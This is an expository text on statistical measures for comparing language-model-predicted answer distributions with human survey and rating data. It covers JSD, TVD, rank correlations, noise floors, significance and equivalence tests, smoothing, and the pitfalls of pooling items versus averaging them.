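Comparing people with other people is a common way to show how good a score could be. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had people read about sports tournaments and judge the athletes' strength and effort. They split the participants into two random halves, compared the halves using the same measures as for the models, and repeated this 1,000 times to get a 95% interval. Their best model's distributions were about as close to people's answers as the two halves were to each other.

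The split-half comparison is a useful reference point, but a model can achieve a lower JSD, because each half has only half of the people and both halves are noisy. With 100 people and five options, two halves of 50 have an average JSD of 0.029 bits, while a perfect prediction compared with all 100 people would average 0.007 bits. A model that matches the split-half value may therefore have a real error of about 0.02 bits.

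The same applies to correlations across items. If the two halves correlate at 0.80, a perfect prediction would correlate with the full sample at about 0.94, because the full sample has half the noise variance of each half and the prediction has none. This calculation is for Pearson correlation and holds only approximately for ρ.

The comparison is fairer if the human sample replaces the model's sample exactly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* does this by holding back half of the human answers for testing. It compares the test half with the simulated answers and with the answers of an equally large sample of people from the other half.

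At the other end of the scale, an even split over the options shows what a prediction without any knowledge would score. On SimBench it has an average TVD of 0.348, compared with 0.191 for the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues convert the TVD into a score:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD of the prediction / average TVD of the even split)

The denominator is an average over all items in the dataset, because the even split has a TVD of zero on items where people are evenly divided. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero.

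Even a perfect prediction can't score 100 if the samples are small. Suppose every item in a dataset has a true split of 70–30 and ten raters. A perfect prediction would have an average TVD of 0.112 from the raters' answers, and the even split would have 0.212, so the perfect prediction would score only 47.

The even split is also easy to beat if people tend to favour the same answers everywhere. *Beyond Averages* uses a harder baseline in a Korean experiment on instant noodle purchases, where the conditions varied between choices. The baseline ignores the conditions and predicts the pooled human distribution for each one. No model beat this baseline at predicting how many packs people would buy. A model could beat an even split without showing that it had learned anything about the effect of the conditions.

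### Resampling items and people

A confidence interval shows how much a model's score might change with a different selection of data. Hu and colleagues report a 95% interval from 39.96 to 41.64 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 40.8, based on the variation among test cases. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.55 and 34.52, with intervals almost two points wide, so their order could easily be due to chance.

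Variation among items includes the noise from the raters only if different people rated each item. If the same people rated every item, an unusual group shifts many reference distributions in the same direction, and resampling items alone misses this. An evaluator can resample both items and raters when the data record who gave each answer. DICES-350, one of the datasets in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), suits this because all 123 raters labelled all 350 conversations. Each round of the bootstrap draws 350 conversations and 123 raters with replacement, rebuilds the reference distributions and computes the score again. The middle 95% of the scores from many rounds form the interval.

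Resampling people adds a second round of sampling noise to the reference, so the resampled JSDs are too high on average. With five options and 100 people, the excess is about 0.007 bits for a perfect prediction, and the evaluator has to correct for it before reporting the interval. To compare two models, it is better to score both on the same resamples and build an interval for the difference, because much of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels out.

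### When a divergence counts as large

Even when the floor is known, evaluators must still decide how far above it a score can be before the prediction is bad. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) object in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that evaluators choose both the measure and the cut-off for a "large" value arbitrarily. They propose a permutation test instead, which pools the human and model answers, repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes a chi-squared statistic each time. If few shuffles give a value as large as the original one, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

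The test was applied to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 498 contentious survey questions. For every demographic group, it rejected equality on at least 75% of them. It would reject a perfect simulation on about 5%, so chance can't explain the result.

But a rejection shows only that there is a difference, which can be trivially small. When the predicted probabilities are known exactly and a question has five options, a JSD is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.7/n bits, where n is the number of respondents. That threshold is 0.0003 bits for 5,339 respondents, the OpinionQA average. For 50 respondents it is 0.034 bits, which is more than prediction B's divergence of 0.021 bits in the tram example. The same model can therefore pass the test on a small survey and fail it on a large one.

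Passing the test doesn't show that a prediction is accurate, either. In simulations, Karasan and Hekimoğlu shifted the mean of one distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation. The JSD test detected the shift in 27% of runs with 200 answers per sample and in 97% of runs with 1,000.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the model's estimate is off by at least a margin ε, rather than assuming no difference. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the estimate is too low by at least ε and the other for whether it is too high by at least ε. If both tests reject, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is smaller than ε. A small sample makes it harder for the model to pass, because it can't rule out a large error.

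Equivalence tests need a lot of data. For a share near 50%, confirming an exact prediction to within two percentage points takes about 1,700 people, even if the observed difference is zero. In one of the paper's worked examples, equivalence within 0.02 is declared with 100 people and 123 model responses per condition. Those samples would be far too small if the outcome were a share near 50%.

The same approach works for JSD if the evaluator checks whether the upper end of a noise-corrected interval lies below a chosen margin. Someone still has to choose the margin, so the objection by Hong and colleagues still partly applies. But the evaluator can base the margin on the decision at stake and set it before seeing the scores. For example, five points is a defensible margin for the "no" share if the city would change its tram plans only if opposition were at least five points higher than predicted.

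## Choosing the measure for the question

The measure, like the margin in an equivalence test, should be chosen to suit the decision that the prediction will inform. An evaluator can ask which mistake would do the most harm and choose a measure that is sensitive to it. The table covers six common needs.

| What the evaluator needs to know | Measure | Reason | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
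| Whether the options are in the right order | τ or ρ | Both depend only on the order | Shares that are far too high or too low |
| Whether one option is grossly misplaced | ρ and the largest rank error | Both react to how far an option moves | Large share errors that leave the ranks unchanged |
| How close the shares are | JSD or TVD | Both compare the shares directly | A wrong winner in a close race |
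| How far off the answers are on an ordered scale | Wasserstein distance | It counts the steps between options | Whether the average or the spread is wrong |
| Whether the model allows for a rare but serious answer | KL divergence or log score, with smoothing | The penalty keeps growing as the predicted share approaches zero | The serious answer itself, if the smoothing is too generous |
| Whether the leading options are right | Top-k overlap or a top-weighted τ | Errors further down count less or not at all | Wrong shares, and errors far down the list |

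Many evaluations need more than one measure. *Posterior Twins* (2026), which simulates human behaviour for business decisions, reports how often the model identifies the most common answer, because some decisions depend only on which option is most popular. It also reports the Wasserstein distance for forecasting, pricing and risk, which depend on the whole distribution.

### The order of options or items

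For the options of a single item, τ is usually easier to explain than ρ, because it is the probability that both distributions rank a random pair of options in the same order, minus the probability that they rank the pair in opposite orders. With three or four options, the choice between τ and ρ hardly matters.

When the evaluator ranks items instead of options, the Pearson correlation is a useful addition to ρ. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of thousands of words with people's, including ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through taste or smell. Most words score close to zero on these two scales, so much of ρ depends on tiny differences among words that hardly anyone associates with a taste or smell. Pearson depends more on words like "lemon", which people rated 4.45 out of 5 for taste.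 It was considerably higher than ρ on both scales. Conde and colleagues recommend always computing both. They also rounded the ratings to whole numbers to check whether the agreement came from differences too small for people to notice.

A model can rank questions well by their average answer but poorly by how much people disagree. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents answered 22 questions from a 2026 survey. Across the questions, ρ was 0.71 for the mean answers but only 0.31 for their variances. Copying the variance of the most similar question in the 2025 survey gave a ρ of 0.43.

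### One option far out of place

Large rank errors lower ρ more than τ, but a low ρ can also come from several smaller errors. In the earlier list of ten problems, moving housing from first to last gives a ρ of 0.455. Reversing the order within the first six problems and within the last four gives the same value, although no problem moves more than five places.

The largest rank error is 9 in the first case and 5 in the second, so it separates the two. It also shows which option to examine. The evaluator should then check that option's shares, because a small error in the shares can cause a large rank error.

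### The shares

SimBench bases its score on total variation distance (TVD). Hu and colleagues rejected KL divergence because it can be infinite when a model predicts 0% for an answer. They accept that JSD, like TVD, is symmetric and bounded, but argue that TVD can be interpreted more directly, as the largest possible error. Prediction A for the tram line has a JSD of 0.092 bits, which has no such simple interpretation. Its TVD is 0.30, which means that no answer or combination of answers is off by more than 30 percentage points.

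JSD has two advantages over TVD. It penalises a model much more for leaving out an answer than for a similar error on a common one, and it is easier to correct for sampling noise. With five equally popular options and 100 respondents, a perfect prediction has an average TVD of 0.08, about 40% of the best model's 0.191 on SimBench. Its average JSD is 0.007 bits, at most about an eighth of that model's 0.057. An evaluator can subtract the noise from JSD because it roughly adds to the real error, whereas in TVD the two partly cancel and simple subtraction doesn't work.

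TVD is the better main figure to report for readers who think in percentage points, while JSD is better if missing answers matter or the samples are small. Computing both takes almost no extra work.

Neither rank correlation nor Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) shows the direction of an error. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) therefore reports the average signed difference for each emotion alongside JSD. A positive difference means the model predicts the emotion too often.

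Some measures use the shares but still miss a whole class of errors. Wang and colleagues tested the correlation between the logarithms of two distributions' shares as an alternative to distance measures. They point out that it cannot detect an error when the distributions differ only in how concentrated they are. If a model raises every true share to the same positive power and rescales the results to sum to one, the correlation is still 1. For example, cubing the tram shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and rescaling gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The log correlation, ρ and τ are all 1 for this prediction, but its JSD is 0.092 bits, the same as prediction A's. Language models are often overconfident, so this correlation should not be the only measure of agreement.

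A third way to report share errors is the number of respondents a model is worth. Bang and colleagues use this unit because a survey planner cannot tell from a distance of 0.02 how many interviews a model could replace. The number equals Σp(1 − p) divided by the model's squared error, after each is averaged over many questions. On the tram question alone, prediction A would be worth 3.7 respondents and prediction B 10.5. The unit is easy to understand, but it is based on squared errors, so it gives little weight to a rare answer missing from the prediction.

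### Answers on an ordered scale

*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses the JS distance for variables whose categories have no order, and the Wasserstein distance where the size of a shift along the scale matters. Deciding which variables have an order takes judgement. The paper treats education as unordered, for example, although its levels have a natural order.

The Wasserstein distance does not show what kind of error it has found. In this example, both predictions have the same distance from the reference:

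| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Wasserstein | Mean | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | | 3.0 | |
| Too narrow | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| Shifted | 10% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.98 |

The first prediction has the right average but leaves out everyone with a strong opinion. The second has almost the right spread but makes people look more favourable than they are. An evaluator can tell them apart by reporting the difference in means and the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the prediction divided by that of the reference. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, reports the spread ratio for each item along with JSD and the Wasserstein distance.

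### Rare but serious answers

The log score is the average of −log₂ q over the answers people gave, where q is the model's probability for each answer. It equals the KL divergence from the reference to the prediction plus the entropy of the reference. That entropy is the same for every model, so the log score and KL divergence rank models identically on the same items.

A predicted 0% can make both measures infinite, so the evaluator needs a smoothing rule. Wang and colleagues add ½ to every option's count before taking logarithms. If a model chose one of k options N times in n answers, that option's smoothed share is (N + ½)/(n + k/2).

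The choice of rule can decide which model wins. In the earlier survey on missed doses, patients split 60%, 39% and 1%, and the 1% take a dangerous double dose. One model predicts 60%, 40% and 0%, and the other 52%, 47% and 1%. The table shows their KL divergences in bits, assuming that the first model's shares come from 100 simulated answers:

| Smoothing of the 0% | Model that omits the double dose | Model that includes it |
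|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.019 |
| Replace with 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| Add half a count to each option | 0.003 | 0.019 |

The half count raises the missing answer's probability to 0.5%, and the model that omits the dangerous answer then has the lower divergence. The second model has no zeros, so its divergence is unsmoothed throughout, and smoothing would barely change it. An evaluator should therefore choose the smoothing rule before seeing any scores.

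If percentages are stated as whole numbers, 0% could mean anything below 0.5%. The evaluator can ask for decimals if a difference that small matters.

KL divergence also combines all the answers into one number, so errors on common answers can outweigh an error on the answer that matters. The same is true of the chi-square divergence, Σ(p − q)²/q, which *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports alongside JSD for a security survey. If the evaluator knows in advance which answer is dangerous, the clearest check is to report that answer's predicted and actual shares.

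### The leading options

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k most popular reference options that are also among the prediction's top k. With k = 1, it shows only whether the model correctly predicted the most common answer. It ignores the order within the top group when k is larger, so prediction B has a top-2 overlap of 1 on the tram question even though it ranks the wrong option first.

The top-k overlap expected by chance is k divided by the number of options. With three options, a random order has an average top-2 overlap of 2/3, and no prediction can score below 1/2. Top-k overlap is therefore more useful for long lists, such as the travel destinations in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. That paper computes ρ over the top k options to compare their order, and measures overlap with the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of options in both lists by the number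 in either. Two top-3 lists that share two options have a top-k overlap of 0.67 but a Jaccard overlap of 0.50, so a paper should state which measure it uses.

A top-weighted τ uses the whole list but gives more weight to pairs near the top. A common choice is to weight a pair with reference ranks i and j by 1/i + 1/j. The coefficient is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the weight of all pairs. In the list of ten problems, moving housing from first to last gives 0.17, and moving street lighting from last to first gives 0.72. Ordinary τ is 0.60 in both cases.

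SciPy's "weightedtau" function uses these weights, but by default it averages two results, one weighted by each list's ranks. Both errors then score 0.44, so thewanted distinction is lost. To weight by the reference alone, the user has to pass the reference first and set the "rank" argument to None.

A model can identify the winner and still predict the rest of the distribution badly. A model that put 100% on "yes" for the tram question would have the right winner, but its TVD of 0.40 would be worse than the 0.27 of an even split. In the puzzle study by Wang and colleagues, each of the three models' most common solution matched people's on 43% of the puzzles. But GPT-5.6 Sol had an average TVD of 0.54 from people, compared with 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.46 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT's answers were also the most concentrated, with an average entropy of 29% of the maximum, compared with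 48% for Claude, 45% for Gemini and 82% for people.

### When the choice changes the result

Hu and colleagues compared three measures on six models from 2024 and 2025, and tested two of the models at two reasoning settings each:

| Model | Rank correlation | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.648 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.646 | 0.209 | 0.070 |
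| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.623 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.620 | 0.216 | 0.069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.609 | 0.230 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.593 | 0.231 | 0.085 |

The first two places and the last two are the same on all three measures. GPT-4.1 beats DeepSeek-V3 on TVD and rank correlation but not on JSD, where the difference is only 0.001. That is too small to support a conclusion, though GPT-4.1 may more often give rare answers too small a share, which JSD penalises more than TVD does.

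The paper reports a correlation of 0.92 between TVD and JSD and of −0.57 between TVD and rank correlation, and concludes that its model comparisons are consistent across measures. It does not specify which values it correlated. They cannot be the eight rows above, which give 0.98 and −0.93. They are also unlikely to be the scores of every model in the benchmark, because an earlier version by Hu and colleagues has the same two figures but covers 24 models instead of 45. They are most plausibly the scores on individual test cases.

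If so, TVD accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank correlation between test cases (0.57² = 0.32). The measures would then rank models similarly but often differ on which questions a model gets right. Such differences are expected when each question has few options, because a rank correlation can then take only a few values. Over thousands of questions, many of these differences average out.

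*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also found weak agreement between measures when comparing models with the World Values Survey. For LLaMA 3, the mean squared distance and the KL divergence had a correlation of 0.276, and the paper recommends using several measures.

In a newer study, the choice of measure did not change the ranking. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether a model's advice reflects what matters to the person asking. They used a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as achievement and tolerance, to build value profiles of 152 people. A second model rated how strongly each response expressed those values, and they compared the ratings with the person's profile on only the values relevant to the situation.

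They used ρ to compare the order of the values, giving tied values their average rank. A response that expresses the top value strongly and the others weakly would get the same ρ as one with only slight differences in the same order, so they added JSD. They also reported top-k overlap for the one, two and three most important values.

ρ and JSD put all eight of their methods in the same order. The best method raised ρ from 0.131 to 0.522 and lowered JSD from 0.176 to 0.126. So it improved the order of the values a lot, but 72% of the original divergence remained. An evaluator who saw only ρ could easily overestimate how closely the responses matched people's priorities. The JSD values need some caution, however. Ratings are not shares, and the result depends on how the researchers convert them into distributions, whereas ρ needs no such conversion.

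### A minimum report

A short set of numbers covers most of these failures:

- TVD in percentage points and JSD in bits, with the noise floor and the score of an even split for each.
- τ-b or ρ, with the number of values ranked, whether they are options or items, and the rule for ties.
- The percentage of items on which the model finds the most common answer, with a tolerance for near-ties.
- The average entropy of the predictions and of the reference, to show whether the model is overconfident.
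- For ordered scales, the Wasserstein distance, the difference in means and the spread ratio.
- For any answer that would be dangerous to miss, its predicted and actual shares.

The evaluator should also set a margin of acceptable error for each measure used to decide whether the model is good enough. *Wrong Together* (2026), which compares simulated and real survey answers across countries, fixed its margins before the comparison. It required an exact match on the most common answer and allowed errors of up to 0.30 scale points in the mean and 0.15 in total variation distance. Separate margins show readers when a model predicts the most common answer but not the share of people who give each answer, so they can see which result applies to their decision.

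## Averaging over items and pooling them

A survey or benchmark has many items, but most papers report one overall score per model. The evaluator can score each item and average the scores, pool the values from all items and compute one score, or average the distributions and compare the averages. These procedures can give very different results for the same predictions, so a margin of acceptable error chosen for one doesn't carry over to another.

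### Scoring each item, then averaging

Most evaluators who use JSD average it over items. This gives every item the same weight, and errors on different items cannot cancel because JSD is never negative. But very different models can have the same average. Suppose one model has a JSD of 0.10 bits on each of 100 items. Another predicts 90 items perfectly, but on the other 10 it puts all its probability on answers nobody gave, for a JSD of 1 bit each. Both average 0.10 bits. Reporting the median and the worst score would distinguish them, because both are 0.10 bits for the first model, while the second has a median of 0 and a worst score of 1 bit.

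An average ρ is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the number of options. On a two-option item without ties, ρ is either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.6 over such items means that the model predicts the right majority option on 80% of them. On five-option items, the same average could mean that the model swapped the first- and third-ranked options on every item.

Items with few options also add more noise. If a model orders n options at random, ρ has an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two options and 0.25 for five. Over 100 items, the average ρ of random orderings has a standard error of 0.10 with two options and 0.05 with five.

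A common recommendation is to apply the Fisher transformation before averaging correlations:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

The evaluator averages the Fisher z values and converts the result back to a correlation. For Pearson correlations in normally distributed data, the z transformation gives a sampling variance of about 1/(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The method fails for short rankings because z is infinite when ρ is 1 or −1. With two options, those are the only possible values, and with three, a random ordering produces one of them a third of the time. One item with ρ = 1 makes the average infinite, and adding an item with ρ = −1 makes it undefined.

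Some programs avoid the infinity by capping ρ just below 1, but the average then depends on the cap. Suppose a model gets a ρ of 0.5 on nine three-option items and 1 on a tenth. The plain average is 0.55. The Fisher average is 0.70 with a cap of 0.999 and 0.80 with a cap of 0.99999. The plain average is the better choice for short rankings.

### Pooling the values, then correlating

An evaluator might avoid short rankings by pooling the shares from all items into two long lists, one predicted and one reference, and computing a single correlation. This rewards the model for predicting larger shares on items with fewer options, even if it can't predict which options are more popular. In the example below, the first item has two options, the second has five, and the model predicts an even split on both.

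| Item and option | Reference (rank) | Prediction (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, first option | 0.70 (1) | 0.50 (1.5) |
| Item 1, second option | 0.30 (3.5) | 0.50 (1.5) |
| Item 2, first option | 0.40 (2) | 0.20 (5) |
| Item 2, second option | 0.30 (3.5) | 0.20 (5) |
| Item 2, third option | 0.15 (5) | 0.20 (5) |
| Item 2, fourth option | 0.10 (6) | 0.20 (5) |
| Item 2, fifth option | 0.05 (7) | 0.20 (5) |

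The pooled ρ is 0.56, although the model's predictions depend only on the number of options. Within each item all its predictions tie, so ρ is undefined for both items. The agreement comes entirely from pairs of options in different items. In any prediction, the average share per option is 1/2 in a two-option item and 1/5 in a five-option item.

Pooling can also hide a complete failure. If the model predicted 45% and 55% on the first item, and 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% on the second, it would rank the options within each item in reverse order. Its ρ would be −1 on each item, but the pooled ρ would be −0.05.

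For the Pearson correlation, the effect can be written exactly. The covariance of the pooled shares is the sum of a within-item part and a between-item part. The shares of an item with B options average 1/B in both distributions, so the between-item part is the variance of 1/B over the pooled values. It is zero if all items have the same number of options and positive otherwise. Subtracting 1/B from every share removes the between-item part. With ranks the separation is not exact, because an item's average rank also depends on how concentrated its shares are.

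Differences between items can inflate scores in the same way when the values within each item are individual people's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines models that predict how specific people will answer. In a collection of studies called the Megastudy, the average predicted and average human answers correlated at 0.774 across 133 items. But the team that ran the Megastudy found an average correlation of only about 0.197 when it compared participants within each item. The model was much better at predicting which items get high answers than which people give them.

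Ahn and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that uses no information about the person and predicts the other participants' average answer to the question. This baseline can also have a high correlation across questions, and it was more accurate than the language model in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100. It used other people's answers to the same question, which the language model did not have. But its success shows that a high correlation across questions is no evidence that a model's predictions reflect anything about the individual.

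Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. The table has seven pairs of values but only two items, and the shares within an item are not independent because they add up to one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the effect of this kind of mistake when ten language models judge pairs of responses. A test that treated all their votes as independent found a significant result in 79% of panels of 100 pairs, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

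### Averaging the distributions, then comparing

The third procedure averages the reference distributions over all items, does the same with the predictions, and compares the two averages. Suppose everyone answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and a model predicts the opposite both times. The JSD on each item is 1 bit, the maximum, but the averaged reference and prediction are both 50–50, so the JSD between them is 0.

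Errors can cancel in this way but cannot add up to more than the average error. If item i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to one,

JSD(Σ wᵢPᵢ, Σ wᵢQᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

This property is called joint convexity, and it follows from the earlier result that merging options never raises JSD. We can label each answer with its item and option, such as "question 1, yes", and multiply its predicted and reference shares by the item's weight. Multiplying both shares by a weight multiplies the answer's contribution to the JSD by the same weight, so the JSD over all the labelled answers is the weighted average on the right. Deleting the item from each label merges "question 1, yes" with "question 2, yes" and gives the averaged distributions on the left. The two sides are equal only if, for each option, the ratio of predicted to reference share is the same in every item where the option occurs.

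The same inequality holds for TVD and KL divergence, but not for the JS distance. Suppose everyone chose option A on one item and B on another, and the model puts all its probability on A for the first and C for the second. The JS distances for the two items are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Averaging the distributions first gives half A and half B for people, and half A and half C for the model. The JSD between these is 0.5 bits, so the JS distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Averaging first can therefore make a model look worse as well as better on the JS distance.

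Averaging over groups of people within an item can hide errors too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found overall answer distributions close to the human ones, but the models exaggerated the differences between groups. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size say yes, and a model predicts 90% and 10%. The overall prediction of 50% is correct, but the JSD is 0.12 bits in each group. A company using these predictions to choose which group to target would expect an 80-point gap when the real one is 10 points.

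Averaging first is still right if the decision depends only on the total. A retailer that supplies all its shops from one warehouse needs to know total demand, so an overestimate for one shop offsets an underestimate for another. If the retailer delivers to each shop separately, it needs the error for each shop.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the predicted answers of all simulated people separately for each question and compares the result with the combined human answers, which gives one JS distance per question. This suits a study of whole populations, and errors on different questions cannot cancel. But the distance does not measure whether the model assigned the right answers to the right people.

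### Items without a correlation

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b are undefined for an item when all the values in one list are equal, and a per-item average usually leaves such items out. Deutsch and colleagues call this the "NaN problem", after the "not a number" value that programs return. A model can raise its average by predicting equal values throughout the items where it would otherwise do worst.

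Suppose a survey has 100 yes/no questions, and a model gets the majority right on all 60 clear ones and on 20 of the 40 close ones. Its average ρ is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.60. If it predicted 50–50 on the 40 close questions instead, they would drop out, and the average over the remaining 60 would be 1.

To test this on real data, Deutsch and colleagues took the scores of Metric-X, a neural program that rates translations, and divided their range into buckets of equal width. Every score in a bucket became the same whole number. When a text's translations were similar in quality, they were likely to fall into one bucket, and that text no longer had a correlation. With few buckets, the average τ-b rose sharply, even though rounding had removed information from the scores. The averages came from different sets of texts, so they were not comparable.

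The problem had already affected a published ranking. On the 2022 English–German data, a scorer called MaTESe had an average τ-b of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X at 0.270. But MaTESe's average covered only 773 source texts, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X, because MaTESe often gives all of a text's translations the same score, which leaves τ-b undefined. On those 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296, higher than MaTESe's 0.281.

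One remedy is to count an undefined correlation as 0, the expected correlation for a random ordering. In the survey example, the model that predicts 50–50 on the close questions would then score 0.60, the same as when it guessed. But Deutsch and colleagues point out that this penalises a scorer for predicting a tie when people's scores are also tied.

Treating the two causes separately avoids that penalty. If the reference values are all equal, the correlation is undefined for every prediction, so the evaluator can exclude the item from the average for all models and assess it with JSD or a measure that gives credit for ties. If only the predictions are equal, the item should stay in the average with a score of 0. All models are then compared on the same items, because predicting a tie does not remove an item. The paper should report how many items fall into each category.

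### Grouping by item, by system or not at all

Machine translation researchers face the same choice between averaging and pooling when they compare a scorer's ratings with people's ratings. Several translation systems each translate many texts, so the evaluator can group the ratings in several ways:

| Grouping | Values in one correlation | Equivalent for survey shares |
|---|---|---|
| By item | All systems' translations of one text | All options of one question |
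| By system | One system's translations of all texts | One option's shares across questions |
| None | All translations of all texts | All options of all questions |
| System averages | Each system's average rating | Each option's average share |

The first two groupings each give many correlations, which the evaluator averages, while the last two each give one. For individual translations, WMT used no grouping in 2021 and each of the first three in 2022.

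The names for these groupings are easy to confuse. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, call the first "input level" and the second "item level". Their "item-level" correlation therefore groups by system, while the "group-by-item" correlation of Deutsch and colleagues groups by text.

Stefano Perrella and colleagues designed "sentinel" metrics in 2024 to test whether such comparisons are fair. A sentinel is a scorer that lacks information it needs to judge translations properly, so a fair comparison should rank it low. One sentinel uses only the source text and another uses only a reference translation, so both give every translation of a text the same score. The third is the translation-only scorer from the discussion of ties.

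DiIanni and Deutsch report how the sentinels performed among 26 scorers on the English–German data from 2024. The table gives Pearson correlations, with ranks in brackets. The last column gives PDP, the correlation of score differences between translations of the same text.

| Scorer | Grouped by item | No grouping | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a strong neural scorer | 0.404 (2) | 0.459 (1) | 0.443 (1) |
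| Sentinel, translation only | 0.298 (11) | 0.306 (10) | 0.223 (16) |
| BERTScore | 0.229 (18) | 0.201 (18) | 0.241 (15) |
| BLEU | 0.196 (22) | 0.149 (22) | 0.151 (23) |
| Sentinel, source only | 0 (25) | 0.262 (13) | 0 (25) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0 (25) | 0.246 (15) | 0 (25) |

Without grouping, a program that never saw a translation ranked above BERTScore and BLEU, two widely used scorers that compare the translation with a reference. This was possible because all systems tend to make more errors on harder texts. Guessing which texts are hard is enough for a moderate pooled correlation, just as knowing the number of options is enough in the survey example. An even-split prediction can therefore serve as a sentinel for survey data. If its correlation is clearly positive, the correlation is measuring differences between items.

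In a second test, DiIanni and Deutsch started from the human scores and, for each text, added the same random amount to the scores of all its translations. This left the differences between translations of the same text unchanged, and only the ungrouped correlation fell.

PDP is a compromise between averaging and pooling, because it pools only the differences within items. When all items have the same number of options, their average shares are equal, so PDP equals the pooled Pearson correlation. When the number of options varies, differences between the items' average shares inflate the pooled correlation, and PDP leaves them out.

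An ungrouped correlation can still suit some purposes. An agency that wants to find the worst translations in a large archive has to compare translations of different texts, and it helps to know which texts are hard. A survey designer who wants to know which answers will be nearly unanimous needs to compare shares across questions.

### Stable measures

Some researchers judge a grouping by how stable its results are. Gao and colleagues combined the four groupings with Pearson's correlation, ρ and τ-b, and used each of the 12 combinations to rank 32 automatic scorers on 30 datasets. The tasks included summaries, stories and translations. They split the texts into random halves 1,000 times and computed Kendall's coefficient between the two resulting rankings of the scorers. The table shows the averages, where 1 would mean that both halves always gave the same ranking:

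| Grouping | Pearson | ρ | τ-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| By item | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| By system | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| System averages | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |

The ungrouped Pearson correlation was the most stable and the best at separating pairs of scorers in significance tests. System averages were especially unstable with the two rank correlations, as expected with only 5 to 16 systems in these datasets. Surveys have the same problem if the evaluator averages the shares before ranking four or five options.

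Gao and colleagues conclude that the ungrouped Pearson correlation is the best of the 12 overall. But stability means only that a measure gives similar results on different samples, and the sentinel results suggest that some of those results reflect the wrong ability. A correlation that partly measures the difficulty of the texts can be very stable, because difficulty is a consistent property of a text. Grouping by item reduces the stability of Pearson only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.768, and it gives no credit to the two sentinels that don't have access to the translation.

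The newer paper *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* presents a more stable way to compare scorers, but for a different purpose. For each pair of translation systems, its measure correlates the difference in human scores with the difference in automatic scores across texts. It then squares each correlation and averages the squares over all pairs. The result estimates the fraction of human ratings an evaluator could save by combining the scorer's ratings with a small human sample.

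On six WMT datasets, this measure gave more stable rankings than four measures that compare whole systems. On the 2023 Japanese–English data, it found a significant difference between the scorers in 500 of 595 pairs, compared with 389 for the Pearson correlation of system averages and 266 for ρ. According to the paper, this doesn't make it a replacement for the others. Because of the squaring, a scorer that exactly reversed every human difference would get a perfect score. Such a scorer could still reduce the number of human ratings needed, since a small human sample would reveal the reversal, but nobody should use its ratings alone.

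### Weights and reporting

Pooling also changes how much each item counts. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) use the example of BLEU, which in simplified form is the share of a translation's words that also appear in a reference. If 8 of 10 words match in one sentence and 45 of 90 in another, the average of the two shares is 0.65, but the pooled share is 53/100 = 0.53, because pooling weights each sentence by its length. Cavalin and colleagues found that averages over sentences agreed much better with human ratings than pooled scores did.

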